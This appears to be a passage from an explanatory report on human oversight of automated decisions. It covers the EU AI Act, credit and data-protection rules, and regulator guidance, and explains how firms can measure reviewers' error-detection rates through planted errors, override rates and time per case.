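The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight of high-risk AI systems between the provider and the deployer. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Legislators have postponed these duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that will support the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI. That would help, because an overseer can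 have every ability listed in Article 14 and still miss most errors.

Under EU consumer credit rules that apply from 20 November 2026, a borrower can ask for human intervention if the lender's assessment of her involves automated processing. She can then get an explanation, give her own account and request a review of the assessment and the decision. These rights apply even if the decision isn't based solely on automated processing, so the lender cannot avoid the duty by adding a loan officer's signature. But the lender doesn't have to look at her case again unless she asks.

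| Rule | Authority | Competence | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with its guidelines | To change the decision | Enough to change the decision | All relevant data | No minimum |
| UK rule, with the ICO's draft guidance | To alter the decision | Training in the system's logic and limits | The data and factors behind the decision | Before the decision takes effect; no minimum |
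| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | To override the output or stop the system | Competence and training | The system's abilities and limits | No minimum |
| EU consumer credit rules | To review the assessment and the decision | Not specified | The borrower's own account | After the borrower asks; no minimum |

None of these rules sets a minimum time for a review. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils by LOTI and Shoosmiths, requires review to be "timely", but this mainly concerns when the review happens. A reviewer could therefore have the authority, training and complete file, but only 90 seconds to read it.

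### What the rules leave out

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, does include time. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls for "appropriate and sufficient time for review". The paper offers no legal interpretation, but it describes what a reviewer needs more fully than the rules do.

The EDPS calls oversight meaningful if the person is actively involved rather than just completing a formality, and effective if it prevents harm or improves outcomes. The definitions overlap, since both mention better decisions. The distinction is still useful because an inspector can tell from a firm's procedures whether a reviewer had authority and information, but has to look at results to learn whether the review worked.

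The EDPS, following a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues, lists four conditions for effective oversight. The reviewer needs a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, the freedom to override the system, and "fitting intentions", meaning she is trying to prevent the harm she was appointed to prevent.

People can have the power to intervene without being free to use it. Between 2014 and 2019, software in Poland's employment offices sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

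The EDPS cites evidence that the condition about intentions matters. In an experiment on hiring and lending decisions, 1,400 professionals were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests first. A loan officer might have enough time, training and authority to reverse a wrong refusal, and still let it stand because it costs her employer very little.

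On 19 October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice for UK financial firms, including 20 short case studies. According to the National Law Review (2026), good practice includes meaningful human oversight rather than box-ticking. Some firms had deployed tools before deciding who was responsible for them, so staff had no clear way to escalate a problem or challenge a decision. Mondaq (2026) adds that compliance, risk and internal audit teams should have the expertise to challenge AI and the authority to intervene. The FCA also warned firms not to rely too heavily on a person to prevent bad outcomes when it may be better to change the model or how the firm uses it.

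Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) notes that the FCA's examples are illustrative and create no new requirements. They therefore set no detection rate for reviewers to reach, and each firm has to find out for itself whether its oversight works.

### Planting errors

A firm can estimate the detection rate, *d*, by giving its reviewers work that contains known errors. In the audit example, the central team would mislabel contracts whose correct classification it knows and mix them into the junior's ordinary work. Somebody outside his team would list the planted errors and withdraw each one before it could affect an audit.

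Suppose the junior catches 30 of 50 planted errors. His measured detection rate is 60%, but with so few errors the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 72%. The firm would need roughly 370 planted errors to narrow it to about five percentage points either side, so it can measure a team much more precisely than one person.

Even a perfect score is weak evidence that reviewers rarely miss errors if the test included only a few planted errors. If reviewers missed 5% of errors, their chance of catching *n* planted errors in a row would be 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when *n* is 59. Reviewers must therefore catch all of at least 59 planted errors before the firm can claim, with 95% confidence, that they miss fewer than 5%. If they miss one, the test must include at least 93 to support the same claim.

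Airports already do something similar with a technique called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional dangerous items into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals, then tells screeners whether they caught or missed them. The EDPS recommends it mainly to keep people alert. It is a good precedent for planting errors in live work, but weaker evidence that doing so would make auditors more alert, because a screener searches the image himself while a junior auditor starts from the tool's answer.

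The test is only useful if the planted errors resemble real ones in frequency and type. A junior who reviews 60 contracts a day sees about 1,200 in a working month, including 12 errors if the tool is wrong 1% of the time. Planting five more errors a month probably wouldn't change how he works, and the firm would reach its 50 in ten months. If it planted all 50 in one month, he would see about five times as many errors as usual and might start looking harder. The firm should also plant both missed clauses and wrong labels, because reviewers may catch one kind more often than the other, as the students in the simulated cockpit did.

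Planted errors can also test a reviewer's intentions. Suppose a lender plants 25 wrong approvals and 25 wrong refusals, and its officers catch 22 of the approvals and eight of the refusals. They catch 60% of the errors overall, but 88% of those that would cost the lender money and 32% of those that would hurt applicants. The lender would then know that its review mostly protects the lender, though the officers may not intend this.

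A reviewer who challenges every result will catch every planted error, so the firm also has to count the correct results he changes. In medicine or public benefits, a planted error could delay a real person's treatment or payment. Hospitals and agencies can avoid this by testing reviewers on archived scans and closed claims.

The method works only where somebody knows the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that knowing it may be impossible for many of the decisions people oversee. A benefits agency could instead test how strongly the software influences its caseworkers. It would give them closed files on which the law allows discretion, each with a randomly chosen recommendation to grant or refuse. If caseworkers granted 80% of the files with a favourable recommendation and 30% of those with an unfavourable one, at least half of the decisions would depend on the recommendation.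 The agency still wouldn't know which decisions were right, but a claimant relying on the SCHUFA ruling could use the result as evidence.

### Why counts of overrides and signatures mislead

Overrides are easier to count than errors, but counting them doesn't measure the detection rate. The hasty junior who reviewed 10,000 classifications overrode 119 of them, and only 20 of those were the tool's errors. A careful colleague who caught all 100 of the tool's errors and wrongly changed 20 correct results would have overridden 120, so both would have an override rate of about 1.2%.

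An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS, which cites the audit, therefore asks whether the officers used independent judgement. By overriding the other 5%, they could have corrected every error if the system was wrong in 5% of cases, but at most a quarter of the errors if it was wrong in 20%. The override rate divided by the error rate, *e*, is therefore an upper limit on *d*. This means a very low override rate can show that a review is weak. A high rate doesn't prove that a review is good, because if a firm set a target for overrides, the junior could meet it by changing contracts at random.

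A count of signatures is even weaker evidence of control. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, argue that approving outputs as a matter of routine provides no oversight. They spent three months with eight university tutors who reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students. The tutors found the work repetitive. They could not tell whether their corrections mattered, even after the researchers redesigned the screen. Their uncertainty was reasonable, since their feedback was used to update the assistant only once.

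The study is small and did not measure how many errors the tutors caught. But it suggests following some of the reviewers' corrections to see whether they changed anything, which a firm can't learn from a count of completed reviews.

The time available per case also helps show whether a reviewer has real control. A junior auditor with 60 contracts to review in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. If a proper reading takes 20 minutes, he can read at most 24 of them, or 40%. Unless something directs him to the right contracts, he can expect to catch at most about 40% of the errors that only a full reading would reveal. The partner can work this out before the audit starts.

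Time records are better at disproving a review than proving one. If the log shows that the junior had a 30-page contract open for 40 seconds, he did not read it properly. If it was open for 20 minutes, he may have read it, or he may have left it open while doing something else.

### What the partner would have to show

The rules on automated decisions do not cover the junior's work, because classifying a company's contract isn't a decision about a person. But the same kinds of evidence would help the FRC judge whether the partner had real control when her team missed the refund clause.

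She would have to show that she could have withheld her opinion, ordered a full reading of certain contracts or stopped her team from using the tool, but not that she had read the contract herself. Her case would be more convincing if partners at the firm had done these things before. She would also need the central team's test results for each type of clause, from before release and after the latest update, as well as the juniors' results on planted errors and the time they had for each contract. All of this evidence would have to date from before she signed.

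She could then estimate how many errors would remain. If the tool gets 1% of 2,000 contracts wrong, it makes about 20 errors. If review catches 60% of them, about eight remain, or between six and 11 if the true detection rate is anywhere from 46% to 72%. The actual number could differ further by chance. With that estimate, she might have had the 50 largest contracts read in full, which takes about 17 hours, and compared refunds paid after the year end with the contracts behind them.

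An error could still get through, but she could explain what she had expected to go wrong and how she had limited the damage, which a partner with only 2,000 ticks in a file could not do. A senior manager at a lender could use similar evidence to show that she took reasonable steps.

### Changing the tool, the workload or the person

The same tests can help the firm decide what to change after a failure, and who should explain it.

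| What the firm finds | What should change | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool misses one type of refund clause on every audit | The tool, and any earlier audits the fault affected | Head of the central team |
| Juniors catch planted errors when they have 20 minutes but not when they have eight | The workload | Whoever set it |
| Juniors miss the errors even with enough time | Training, or who reads those contracts | Whoever judged the juniors competent |
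| Juniors report a fault and nobody corrects it | The power to stop or change the tool | Whoever received the reports and could have acted |
| One junior repeatedly skips contracts that he had time to read | His supervision, and then his role | The junior |
| The partner knew that the review was weak and signed anyway | Who may sign | The partner |

More than one row may apply to the same failure. The partner can remain accountable to the regulator for the opinion while someone else explains the fault that caused the failure.

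The firm can often choose between improving the tool and improving the review. If the tool makes 20 errors and reviewers catch 60% of them, eight remain. The firm can cut that to four by halving the tool's error rate or by raising the detection rate to 80%. If raising the detection rate means giving juniors 20 minutes per contract instead of eight, it takes another 400 hours on this client alone. A better tool would help every client, and both the FCA and the EDPS warn against relying on a reviewer to make up for a system's faults. The extra reading makes more sense when the errors depend on facts that no version of the tool could find in the contracts.

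Firms should be slow to blame a junior who misses an error. If a typical junior catches 60% of errors, missing one is weak evidence of carelessness. Even catching only three out of ten may be bad luck, since in a team of 20 equally good juniors, about one would do that badly by chance. If firms punish juniors for such results, they may start flagging every doubtful contract to protect themselves.

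A sole practitioner can't plant errors in her own work, because she would know where they were. A professional body could provide test contracts with hidden answers, so she could test both herself and her tool. Otherwise, if her clients have 200 contracts between them, she could read them all in about 67 hours.
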